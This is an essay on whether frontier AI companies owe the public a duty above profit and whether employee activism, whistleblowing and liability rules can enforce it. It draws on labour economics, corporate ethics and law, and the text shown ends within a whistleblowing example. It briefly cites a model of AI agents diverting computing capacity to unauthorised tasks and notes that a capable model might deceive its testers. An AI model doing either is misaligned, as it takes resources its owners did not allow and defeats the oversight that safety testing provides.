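# Should AI professionals hold their companies to a duty to society above profit? The arguments and the record of employee pressure

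## The question, the people and the terms

Since the late 2010s, employees of technology companies have tried to influence how their employers build and sell artificial intelligence (AI), out of concern for the public more than for their own pay. In an early and well-known case, Google staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Similar disputes later arose at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) describes elite researchers as the leaders of a revolt inside their own companies.

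These disputes raise three questions. The first is whether companies that build advanced AI owe society a duty that outranks profit, one that would require them to accept lower profit when the alternative is serious harm to the public. The second is whether people who work in the industry should hold their companies to that duty. The third is whether pressure from employees changes what companies do.

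Even if a company owes the public a duty above profit, its employees may be poorly placed to enforce it. An engineer may see only one part of a system, may have signed a secrecy agreement, and may own shares that would lose value if the company gave up profit to meet that duty. Engineers are also unelected, and a regulator or a court might enforce the duty better.

Employee pressure can also succeed when its aim is bad. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, describes how staff at an AI lab threatened to leave en masse after the board fired their chief executive, and got the chief executive back. This is good evidence of the employees' power, but it doesn't show whether the public gained. The same employees could unite to stop a safety delay that threatened the value of their shares.

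### Who AI professionals are, and why some have leverage

An AI professional is anyone who does skilled work building, testing, selling or governing AI systems. Most are researchers, engineers and policy staff at AI companies. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) covers a wider group that also includes university faculty, graduate students and campaigners. AI professionals can put pressure on a company in a way that most campaigners can't, by withholding labour the company needs.

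How much that matters depends on bargaining power, which Belfield, drawing on labour economics, defines as the ability to impose losses on the other side if there is no agreement, and to avoid or absorb one's own. Scarce skills help with both. An engineer's threat to quit is more serious if finding a replacement would take a year rather than a week and a project would stall in the meantime. An engineer who is that hard to replace probably also has other offers.

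The Brookings commentary repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. This is hearsay, and the commentary adds that the number has grown, but the hiring market also suggests that such people are scarce. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes labs hiring from one small pool at extraordinary pay. In July 2026 alone, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Executives have also noticed that scarcity gives researchers political leverage. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, advising researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet".

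Belfield went through five conditions that decide how much power workers have and found four of them favourable to AI staff:

- their companies' products need constant upkeep and, in many cases, the goodwill of consumers;
- replacements are hard to find;
- demand for talent exceeds supply;
- the staff are fairly willing to act together.

Employers have had the advantage in bargaining. Few technology workers belong to unions, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements that limit what they can say even after they leave. A 2026 commentary in IPS Journal puts union membership in American professional and technical services at 1.3%, though it also reports that Google DeepMind's staff in Britain had just decided to unionise.

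A researcher with a doctorate in machine learning has a great deal of this leverage, while a contractor who labels data for a few cents a task has almost none. The researchers' leverage may not last. Belfield expected universities to turn out more qualified people, and some researchers told Axios of a newer worry, that AI systems will automate much of the work that makes them valuable. Brookings notes that even the most sought-after researcher may be unable to stop a model's release, because training a model can cost billions of dollars and executives control the budget.

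### Equity and vesting

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or options. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, so its holder gains if the share price rises above that price. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 staff, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fortune (2026) cites.

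Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, in November 2026. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026), Cameron found from the company's filings that employees held around 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion units of other equity. The options were therefore worth about $80 each on average. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, gives a total of $232 billion for 5,300 employees, or an average of about $44 million each.

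Early hires with very large holdings pull that average up. Cameron reports one estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, which would put the median employee nearer $10 million than $44 million. The same estimate puts 600 employees above $100 million, while Fore, citing CNBC, says at least 400. On any of these figures, employees have a large stake in the share price. The filings imply about 550,000 shares and options per employee, so a one-dollar fall in the share price would cost the average holder about half a million dollars. Brookings argues that employees have less incentive than their leaders to maximise the value of company stock. That is true compared with a founder who holds some $20 billion, but the employees' incentive is hard to call weak. Brookings also concedes that the line between worker and owner is blurred at an AI lab.

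Employees' equity vests, meaning that they come to own it in stages. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual schedule, in which employees receive nothing for a year and then the first 25% of the package. This initial wait is called the cliff. Anyone who resigns or is dismissed before the year ends gets no equity, so employees who object during that year risk losing all of it. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December. The stated purpose, which Fortune (2025) quotes from the Wall Street Journal, was to let new employees "take risks" without fear of dismissal before their first equity vested. OpenAI was competing for recruits at the time, but the change also reduces the equity that new employees risk losing if they dissent.

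Employees who leave still forfeit any unvested equity, though a rival may make up the loss. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta's offers to researchers at other labs included compensation for the equity they would give up. Someone who resigns on principle and joins no competitor receives no such payment, so leaving the industry costs much more than moving to another lab.

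Vested shares can have the opposite effect once their owner is free to sell, because a person with several million dollars in the bank can afford to lose a job. Fore reports that Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the company's 2026 earnings, which leaves more than half for later. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether many would leave, and it is too early to tell.

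### Voice, exit, refusal and disclosure

The usual terms for how discontented people respond to an organisation come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to decline in a firm, an organisation or a state. People can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and try to put things right, which he calls voice. Loyalty is the attachment that delays exit and gives people a reason to speak.

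Hirschman had customers, members and citizens in mind. *Employee Voice Before Hirschman* credits Freeman and Medoff with first applying the theory to employees, in 1984, and points out that writing on employee voice is about a century older than either book. The fit is imperfect. A shop can do little to a customer who complains, whereas an employer can retaliate, by dismissal, demotion or some other punishment. Employees also have options that a simple choice between leaving and speaking tends to hide, so it helps to name four:

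- Voice means objecting, inside the company or in public. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse classified work for the Pentagon, as IPS Journal recounts.
- Exit means quitting. The researcher Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in order to leave Anthropic, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*.
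- Refusal means declining a piece of work. In April 2018, Belfield relates, 50 signatories pledged to stop all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. An employee does much the same by staying in the job and turning down a project.
- Disclosure means revealing information that the company has kept to itself. Brookings mentions AI lab staff who asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, to investigate their own company. Disclosure becomes whistleblowing when an insider reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

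People combine these. Coxon left and then gave an interview, which is exit followed by voice.

The combination matters because exit alone conveys little information. In a follow-up article to the book, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), Hirschman contrasted the detailed information in a complaint with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". The article also describes customers who switch back and forth between equally unsatisfactory suppliers. Each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them, so none learns that anything is wrong. The AI labour market looks rather like this. Axios reports that researchers move between a handful of labs for money, computing power, status or ideological reasons. A resignation on grounds of conscience looks like any other until the person explains it.

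Exit can also weaken the voice of those who remain, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have been the most active critics. Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* summarizes Hirschman's book and gives his example of public schools that lose their most demanding parents to private ones. Similarly, a lab whose most worried safety researchers resign may face fewer objections the following year. But scarce employees get their bargaining power from the possibility of exit, so a credible threat to leave strengthens their demands even though actually leaving removes them as critics inside the company.

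Employees also have a reason to free-ride by letting a colleague take the risk of complaining, since everyone benefits if the company drops a dangerous practice. Hirschman thought free-riding explained much apparent apathy. But he observed that some people find taking part rewarding in itself when the public interest is at stake. He expected customers to complain about a health hazard in a food product but to stop buying it if its taste declined. If employees behave the same way, they should be more likely to petition when they fear a system is dangerous, and to resign when they are disappointed with their pay.

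### Measuring whether pressure works

A petition can "work" in several senses, and accounts of employee activism often slide from one to another. Four steps keep them apart:

1. Response: the company answers, for instance with a meeting or a statement.
2. Concession: the company changes something after employees demand it.
3. Lasting change: the concession is still in force two years later.
4. Reduced harm: the public suffers less harm than it would have suffered without the pressure.

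A company gives up little by responding to employees, and managers can even use a response to defuse discontent. Psych Safety cites Hirschman's example from the Johnson administration, where officials gave a doubter the role of devil's advocate, listened from time to time, and found the advice easy to discount.

A concession is more substantial, but by definition it only has to come after the pressure, not be caused by it. Soon after the boycott of KAIST began, the university clarified that it would not work on autonomous weapons. The public sequence of events would be the same whether the university had been planning such work, in which case the researchers won a concession, or had never meant to do it, in which case they won a clear public statement.

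The two-year mark is a convention, chosen to fall after the news coverage has ended and plans have first changed. Belfield wrote in early 2020 that activism had temporarily paused, "and perhaps lastingly complicated", the American military's relations with technology companies. Google had decided to let its Maven contract lapse less than two years earlier, so it was too early to apply the mark to that decision.

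Researchers rarely observe whether employee pressure reduces harm. Some of the harms that worry AI professionals are catastrophes that have not happened, and a year without one proves little about whether any one petition worked. Companies hold much of the relevant data. Another firm may take up the work that the first one drops, and other people replace employees who resign. Journalists, customers and regulators often press for the same change at the same time as employees.

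So a before-and-after comparison is not enough to show what employee pressure achieved. Suppose a city has 40 wrongful arrests a year from faulty face recognition. Engineers persuade their company to stop selling to the police, and the next year the number falls to 30. In similar cities where no company withdrew, the number falls from 40 to 31 because the software is improving everywhere. The best estimate is then that the engineers prevented one wrongful arrest rather than ten. This estimate depends on finding similar cities, and for a decision at a single frontier lab there may be nothing comparable.

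### Kinds of evidence, and selection bias

Five kinds of evidence bear on the three questions. Moral argument can show what a duty to society would require and which premises someone must reject to deny it. Law establishes what directors may or must do, who can take them to court, and what protection an employee has. Surveys and counts measure how common an opinion or a protest is. Statistical studies and laboratory experiments are best for telling cause from coincidence, though a result from another industry or a laboratory may not hold at an AI company. Case histories show who demanded what and what the company did next.

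Case histories are also the most exposed to selection bias, which arises when the cases we can see differ from those we cannot. Suppose employees start 100 campaigns and win 20. Newspapers cover 15 of the wins, because a company changing course is news, but only 10 of the 80 failures. A careful reader of the press then knows of 25 campaigns, 15 of them successful, and concludes that pressure works 60% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

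Belfield's survey of activism from 2013 to 2019 cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because it discusses high-profile actions as illustrations. It does include some whose success was unclear, such as protests over contracts with US immigration agencies.

The bias can also run the other way. A manager who quietly drops a plan after three engineers object leaves no public trace, and both sides may prefer that. Non-disclosure agreements hide wins as well as losses. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages from Slack, the workplace chat service. If those messages had stayed inside the company, the public record might be missing a win for employees.

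Nobody outside the companies knows which of these distortions is larger. Calculating a reliable success rate would require a list of every attempt, including those that never got past a chat channel, and outsiders seldom have one. Still, one famous, well-documented case is enough to show that employees can win a concession.

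## The moral case that AI firms owe society more than profit

The classic argument against a corporate duty to society above profit is *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), a New York Times essay by the economist Milton Friedman. It defends shareholder primacy, the view that managers should run a company for its shareholders, within the law and basic ethics. Friedman argues that an executive is the owners' employee, and owners generally want to make money. An executive who spends company funds on a social aim is therefore spending other people's money, because shareholders earn less, customers pay more, or workers take home lower wages. Friedman compares this to taxation, since the executive decides whom to tax, how heavily, and how to spend the proceeds, though no one elected them to do so.

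Friedman also doubts that executives would do the job well. Someone who is good at making and selling a product has no special knowledge of how to bring down inflation, a social aim people urged on business in 1970. Friedman argues that those who consider certain problems too urgent to wait for politics have failed to persuade a majority and now want to get their way by undemocratic means.

In his essay, Friedman does set limits on the pursuit of profit. A company must obey the law and "ethical custom", and it must compete "without deception or fraud". An AI company that lied to its customers about a dangerous test result would break these rules, even if the lie raised its share price. Owners may also choose a goal other than profit, as the founders of a hospital do. Executives may follow their consciences with their own time and money, and may even refuse to work for particular corporations.

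One of Friedman's examples raises a problem for his argument. He says an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify is taxing shareholders. But the pollution also takes something from the neighbours, who had no vote either. If taxation without representation is wrong, it seems at least as wrong for a company to impose a serious risk on bystanders without asking them. Friedman would presumably say that the legislature should tax or ban the pollution. That is a good answer once the legislature has acted, but it doesn't settle what a company owes its neighbours before then.

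### Stakeholders and market failures

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman offered the main rival to Friedman's view. Freeman and Reed (1983) described a shift in management thinking from the stockholder to the stakeholder, meaning any group that can affect a company's activities or be affected by them. *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"* (Freeman, Wicks and Parmar, 2004) argues that shareholders' rights are real but can give way to other claims, and can't justify limiting other people's freedom without their consent. Freeman and his co-authors don't think this is bad for shareholders, because a company makes money by giving customers, staff, suppliers and communities reasons to keep dealing with it. They think managers should therefore look for arrangements in which all these groups gain, and settle conflicts before anyone stops dealing with the company.

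This works best for people who can stop dealing with the company. In *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI* (Baldwin and Loukides, 2024), the technology publisher O'Reilly describes paying its authors when its AI products use their work. An author who was paid nothing could take the next book to another publisher, but a bystander to an AI catastrophe has no deal with the company to end. Freeman and colleagues' principle about consent protects the bystander, but their practical advice on conflicts gives managers much less reason to do so.

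The philosopher Joseph Heath reaches a duty to bystanders by asking why society lets companies pursue profit at all. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, a review of Heath's book of that name, explains his answer, the market failures approach. Under the right conditions, competition for profit leads to an efficient outcome, in which no change could help one person without harming another. Those conditions include prices that reflect all the costs of a product. When the conditions fail, a company can profit by making other people worse off, and the usual justification for seeking profit no longer applies. Heath concludes that companies should:

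- minimise their negative externalities, meaning the costs that fall on people who took no part in the decision;
- reduce the gap between what they know and what others know;
- not oppose regulation that aims to correct a market failure.

On this view Friedman was right to demand open competition and honesty, but stopped too early in listing what a market needs.

AI already produces externalities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a similar gap in an economic model of companies whose AI agents divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task. Diversion cuts the owner's output, which makes the remaining useful work more valuable at the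 margin. This restrains an agent whose objective also includes the company's profit. But because the restraint comes from the company's own losses, investors may still fail to account for all the damage when the agents also harm other firms.

Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, object that even a perfectly competitive, efficient market can do significant harm that Heath's approach doesn't rule out. This objection matters less for catastrophic AI risk, which outsiders bear without compensation and which Heath's rules therefore cover. The Notre Dame reviewer asks why a company would give up lawful profit for the sake of market efficiency. Often it wouldn't, but it can have a duty to do so even without a financial motive.

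### A release that pays shareholders and costs the public

Profit and the public interest can diverge widely. Suppose a company worth $500 billion would make $20 billion more profit by releasing a new model early than by waiting for further safety work, but releasing early adds a 0.5% chance of a disaster that does $20 trillion of harm. Harm on that scale is plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

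The expected social cost is 0.5% of $20 trillion, or $100 billion. Shareholders can lose at most the company's $500 billion value, so their expected loss is 0.5% of that, or $2.5 billion. If the company's whole value went to the victims after a disaster, the expected gains and losses would be as follows.

| Expected effect of early release | Shareholders | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
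| Extra profit | +$20 billion | 0 | +$20 billion |
| Disaster | −$2.5 billion | −$97.5 billion | −$100 billion |
| Net | +$17.5 billion | −$97.5 billion | −$80 billion |

With these figures, early release is bad for society as a whole once the added chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%, but shareholders still gain from it until that chance reaches 4%. Between those two points, a manager who follows the profit motive will release early even though doing so is worse overall.

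The gap comes from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but owe nothing more. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that the rule is commonly seen as a subsidy to entrepreneurship, and that the company itself is still liable. For most accidents, the company's own assets are enough to pay the victims.

The table treats shareholders as if they owned only the company's shares. A pension fund that holds shares across the whole economy would lose a great deal in a $20 trillion disaster, and might well want the company to wait. Then Milton Friedman's rule that managers should serve the owners' desires would favour waiting. But a manager who looks only at the company's share price would still release.

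### What liability, insurance and regulation can repair

Holding companies liable for the harm they cause gives them a reason to prevent it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that this makes liability the best central tool for governing frontier AI. Liability works well when the company can pay. Suppose early release instead carried a 25% chance of $400 billion of harm. The expected social cost would still be $100 billion, but the company could cover the damage in full. It would wait, because early release would risk an expected $100 billion to gain $20 billion. In the original example, the company can pay only 2.5% of the damage, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof.

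Victims also have to show who harmed them, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many harms from AI are diffuse and hard to trace. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents but creates no new liability for harm. The paper proposes that developers that keep their methods secret should have to prove that their models did not cause a reported harm.

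In a post, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes how liability law could address disasters too big for anyone to pay for. Courts could make companies pay punitive damages for smaller accidents associated with the risk of such a disaster. LawAI concedes that this fails if the disaster comes without smaller accidents first.

Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to pay for damage. In the example, however, the company and its insurer would together have to cover $4 trillion of damage before early release stopped being profitable, since 0.5% of $4 trillion is $20 billion. Insurers usually exclude catastrophic risks, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a legal mandate that would lead the major developers to form a specialised insurer for such risks, ideally one they own jointly.

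An insurer can also reduce the risk of an accident by inspecting the company, charging more for dangerous practices or refusing cover. But insured companies have less to lose from an accident. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) found that compulsory cover tends to improve precautions if the insurer can observe them, and to weaken them if it can't.

Ben Gil Friedman proposes that the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot. If those rivals were worth $3 trillion together, the early release would expose them to an expected loss of $15 billion, which would give them a strong reason to watch their competitor and press it to wait. The company's own calculation would change only if that pressure had some effect. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme also does nothing unless courts find the responsible company liable.

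Regulators can act before any harm occurs, and a ban on release works whether or not the company could pay damages. A tax equal to the expected harm, $100 billion in this case, would work too. But to set the tax or justify the ban, a regulator has to know roughly how dangerous the model is, and much of the evidence is inside the company.

### Why AI developers might have a special duty

Many companies create externalities. The argument that AI developers have a special duty starts from the general moral principle that anyone who knowingly exposes others to a grave risk, without their consent and without an effective outside check, must hold back until the risk is acceptably small. The argument applies this principle to AI developers through four premises.

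1. They impose risks on people who have not consented.
2. They know more about those risks than regulators do.
3. The harm could be vast and irreversible.
4. The law lags behind the technology.

**Consent.** The mathematician Olle Häggström opens *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two relatives. Häggström remarks that the driver at least asks permission, whereas AI companies have asked almost nobody. He accepts that people impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive a car, and that no large engineering project could go ahead if everyone had a veto. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which well-informed voters decide about AI risk.

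So the lack of individual consent isn't enough to make a release wrong. The size of the risk also matters, and people disagree widely about how much risk is tolerable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases. Twenty releases like the one in the invented example would carry a combined risk of nearly 10%.

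Developers learn about their models before outsiders do. *The Conscience Fallacy* cites the evaluator METR's argument that testing just before public release is inadequate because risk arises earlier, during development and internal use. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies safety tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility.

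Developers can know more than regulators and still know little. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model might deceive its testers. A developer therefore can't be confident that the added risk is 0.5% rather than 5% or 0.05%. Häggström concludes that developers must convincingly show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. It is more reasonable to ask for stronger evidence as the possible harm grows, and to treat a company's ignorance as a reason not to release, than to demand proof. If Häggström's requirement meant proof, it would stop almost anything, since nobody can prove that a new technology will never cause a disaster.

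One premise of the moral case is the scale of the danger, which industry leaders themselves have described as enormous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. These are personal judgements, and nobody has measured the probability. A reader who finds such scenarios far-fetched can reject this premise and conclude that AI developers owe the public little beyond ordinary product safety, but an executive who sincerely believes in a 10% risk cannot.

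Irreversibility matters because safety rules usually improve after accidents, as when investigators study a crash and manufacturers change the design. If the first serious failure is permanent, there is no later chance to apply what people learn from it.

**Law.** Ben Gil Friedman argues that AI develops faster than regulators can respond, and that a rule based on a fixed model size may miss dangerous smaller models built later. This gap varies by jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, but it also lets the European Commission designate other models, which partly addresses this concern. Where adequate law exists, developers mostly need to follow it honestly. Developers who lobbied against regulation can't fairly use the lack of it as an excuse, and Heath's rule against opposing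 corrective regulation would forbid that lobbying.

Experts broadly agree that developers carry much of the responsibility for AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to rate the responsibility of different actors from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all of 24 risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly on most. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high rating reflects what developers can do as well as what they owe.

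### Nuclear power, drugs and aviation

Other industries also expose the public to serious risks, and society rarely leaves the precautions to the companies alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) compares AI with several of them. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can get money quickly, but a large enough accident would do far more damage than the cap covers, as in the invented example. Operators also remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. An equivalent rule for AI would make developers liable for what thieves do with a poorly guarded model.

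In aviation, software makers must keep records throughout development, and public authorities audit them. Kierans and colleagues argue that this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability.

Drug companies usually have to satisfy a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. They test it first on volunteers who have given informed consent, and most side effects fall on patients who chose to take it. A catastrophic AI failure could kill people who had never used the product or agreed to the risk, so in that respect the case for caution is stronger for AI than for medicines. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because AI risk is harder to measure. A clinical trial can estimate how often a drug causes a known side effect, and engineers have decades of data on how aircraft fail. AI developers have no equally reliable way to estimate the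 chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe.

Selling a drug known to be deadly would be wrong even in a country with no drug regulator, so the law specifies and enforces a duty that already existed. This is a reply to Milton Friedman's defenders, who could say that all three industries support their view because legislatures imposed these rules instead of relying on executives' consciences. Companies can also comply with rules formally without serving their purpose. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that nuclear governance in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while the official procedures carried on.

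They also cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but the court did not excuse the owner, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Likewise, an AI company cannot excuse itself by saying that it tests as much as its rivals do.

### A narrow duty, a broad duty and four objections

These arguments support a narrow duty not to impose grave risk on the public, even if avoiding it reduces profit. They give much less support to a broad duty to promote the good, for instance by curing diseases, sharing wealth or deciding which values AI systems should spread. Similarly, a factory can have a duty to keep its neighbours' river clean without having a duty to build them a hospital. Whether directors may give up profit for either purpose is a separate question of company law.

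#### Nobody elected the company

This is Friedman's objection, and it is a good one against the broad duty. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, makes a similar point about Anthropic's constitution, the document in which the company sets out how its models should behave. Publishing the constitution makes it transparent but doesn't give the company democratic authority to write it. The same question of authority arises when a company claims a mission to steer civilisation. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds that AI chief executives' public essays present advanced AI as inevitable and their own companies as indispensable.

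The narrow duty requires less. Nobody elected the company to release the dangerous model either, and waiting leaves the public free to decide later. Someone still has to judge which risks are grave, and a company that does so alone exercises power over everyone who would have benefited from the model's release, which is a reason for public bodies to set the threshold. Until they do, the company has to make the decision itself, because releasing the model is also a choice.

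#### Restraint hands the lead to less careful rivals

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Suppose that if the company in the example waits, there is a 60% chance that a careless rival takes its place with a model that has a 1% chance of causing the same disaster. The expected harm is then $120 billion from waiting and $100 billion from releasing. If the chance of replacement is only 20%, the expected harm from waiting falls to $40 billion, and waiting is much safer. If the rival would release its model either way, the company's own release adds to the danger.

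The objection can therefore be correct, but it depends on estimates that every competitor has an incentive to skew in its own favour. According to Häggström, the founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each new company added a competitor to the race. A developer that believes competition forces it to rush should at least support rules that would also bind its rivals, since those rules would remove its reason for rushing.

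#### Delay withholds benefits

The table above includes only the company's profit as a gain, but customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it. Early release would be worthwhile on expected value if it brought the public more than $80 billion in further benefits, which is quite possible for a model that speeds up medical research.

Most of those benefits would still arrive if the company waited, whereas the disaster would be permanent. But patients could die during the delay, so a company can't treat waiting as harmless. Even if the benefits of early release outweighed the risks overall, that wouldn't settle the matter, because the people who gain may not be the ones who would die in a disaster, and the latter never agreed to the risk. The larger the possible harm to them, the harder it is for a private company to justify taking that risk on their behalf.

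#### A duty to everyone lets managers answer to no one

Heath objects that under stakeholder theory, managers with many groups to serve can justify almost any decision by naming a group that gains from it, and the best-organised groups get the most attention. Freeman and colleagues think critics exaggerate the difficulty. They argue that a single-minded focus on shareholder value makes misconduct easier to rationalise, and give the fraud at Enron as an example. Heath draws the opposite lesson from Enron because he thinks its managers weren't even looking after the shareholders.

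The complaint has less force against the narrow duty, because outsiders can check whether a company is meeting it. Before training a model, the company can state how much added risk it would accept and which test results would make it stop. Independent testers can then compare its decision with what it promised. A manager who holds back a model for some private reason, or releases one that failed its tests, would have to explain why the decision differed from the promise.

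## What individual AI professionals owe the public

A company acts only through people. If it has a duty not to impose grave risks on the public, some of the people who test, approve and sell its models must have duties too, or nobody would be obliged to carry out the company's duty. But not every employee bears the whole duty, because a payroll clerk has no say over when a model is released, while the head of safety may be able to stop the release.

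According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh argues that even if companies have no social obligations, individuals do, and many people can best meet theirs through the companies they work for. So a reader who agrees with Milton Friedman about companies could still think that engineers owe the public something.

### Professional codes

Engineers have long had a written duty of this kind. The American National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If a manager overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers life or property, the engineer must "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers may not use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts. The society says its code applies to individuals in any form of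 business because "real persons" do the work and set the policies.

Members of IEEE, the international society of electrical and electronics engineers, make the same promise about public safety and agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". In 2018 the ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, revised its code for computing professionals. The code states that "the public good is the paramount consideration" when professionals have to weigh several principles, and it requires every ACM member to commit to ethical conduct. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) reports that, under the code, companies and their staff should keep some products off the market if they can't reduce the ill effects.

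Enforcement is much weaker in computing. In the United States, a state medical board can take away a doctor's licence, a court can disbar a lawyer, and a state board can stop a licensed engineer from practising. AI researchers don't need a licence. The ACM can discipline its members, but a person can build frontier models for a whole career without joining. Some engineers don't need a licence either, since many states exempt those who work for manufacturers.

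A licence also protects its holder. If an employer orders a licensed engineer to approve an unsafe bridge, the engineer would risk their career by complying, and so would any licensed replacement. The NSPE tells engineers to notify the authorities and withdraw from a project if the client insists on plans that fall below the applicable standards. An AI researcher who refuses to approve a model has no licence to point to, and often no agreed standard for how much testing is enough.

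AI professionals still have a duty to the public even though they need no licence. Xconomy lists journalists among the professionals whose standing the ACM wanted for computer workers. Journalists in most democracies don't need a licence either, but few people think this entitles them to invent quotations. Even a code that nobody enforces can make it easier for employees to refuse. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* repeats a young programmer's reaction to the ACM's code: "Now I know what to tell my boss".

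### When must an employee blow the whistle?

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test for going outside the company. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* sets out five conditions, which in outline are:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior, who will do nothing effective about it.
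3. The employee has tried the other internal channels, or as many of them as the urgency and the employee's own safety allow.
4. The employee has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to think that disclosure will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

On the usual reading, an employee who meets the first three conditions may blow the whistle, and one who meets all five must. Preventing serious harm can outweigh loyalty to the company, but an employee isn't morally required to make a huge personal sacrifice for a disclosure that will probably fail. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle?* is among the stricter versions, requiring documented evidence before an employee may blow the whistle at all. That makes sense because a mistaken accusation can badly hurt innocent colleagues.

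In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis (1996) thinks this theory doesn't fit what we know about real whistleblowers. His example is Roger Boisjoly, a rocket engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly testified to a presidential commission after the shuttle had broken apart and killed its crew, so his testimony couldn't prevent the harm, but it is still a classic case of whistleblowing. A defender of De George can reply that the testimony might have prevented the next accident.

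Davis bases the duty on complicity, meaning a person's own part in a wrong. In a later version of his argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, an employee must blow the whistle when she believes that her company is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows.

Suppose an engineer maintains the software that a frontier lab uses to test whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. The plan called for 400 hours of expert testing. She learns from the logs that the team stopped after 90 because executives had moved up the launch, but the company's safety report describes the testing as complete. Her manager and the head of safety both tell her to drop it. A regulator could still delay the launch.

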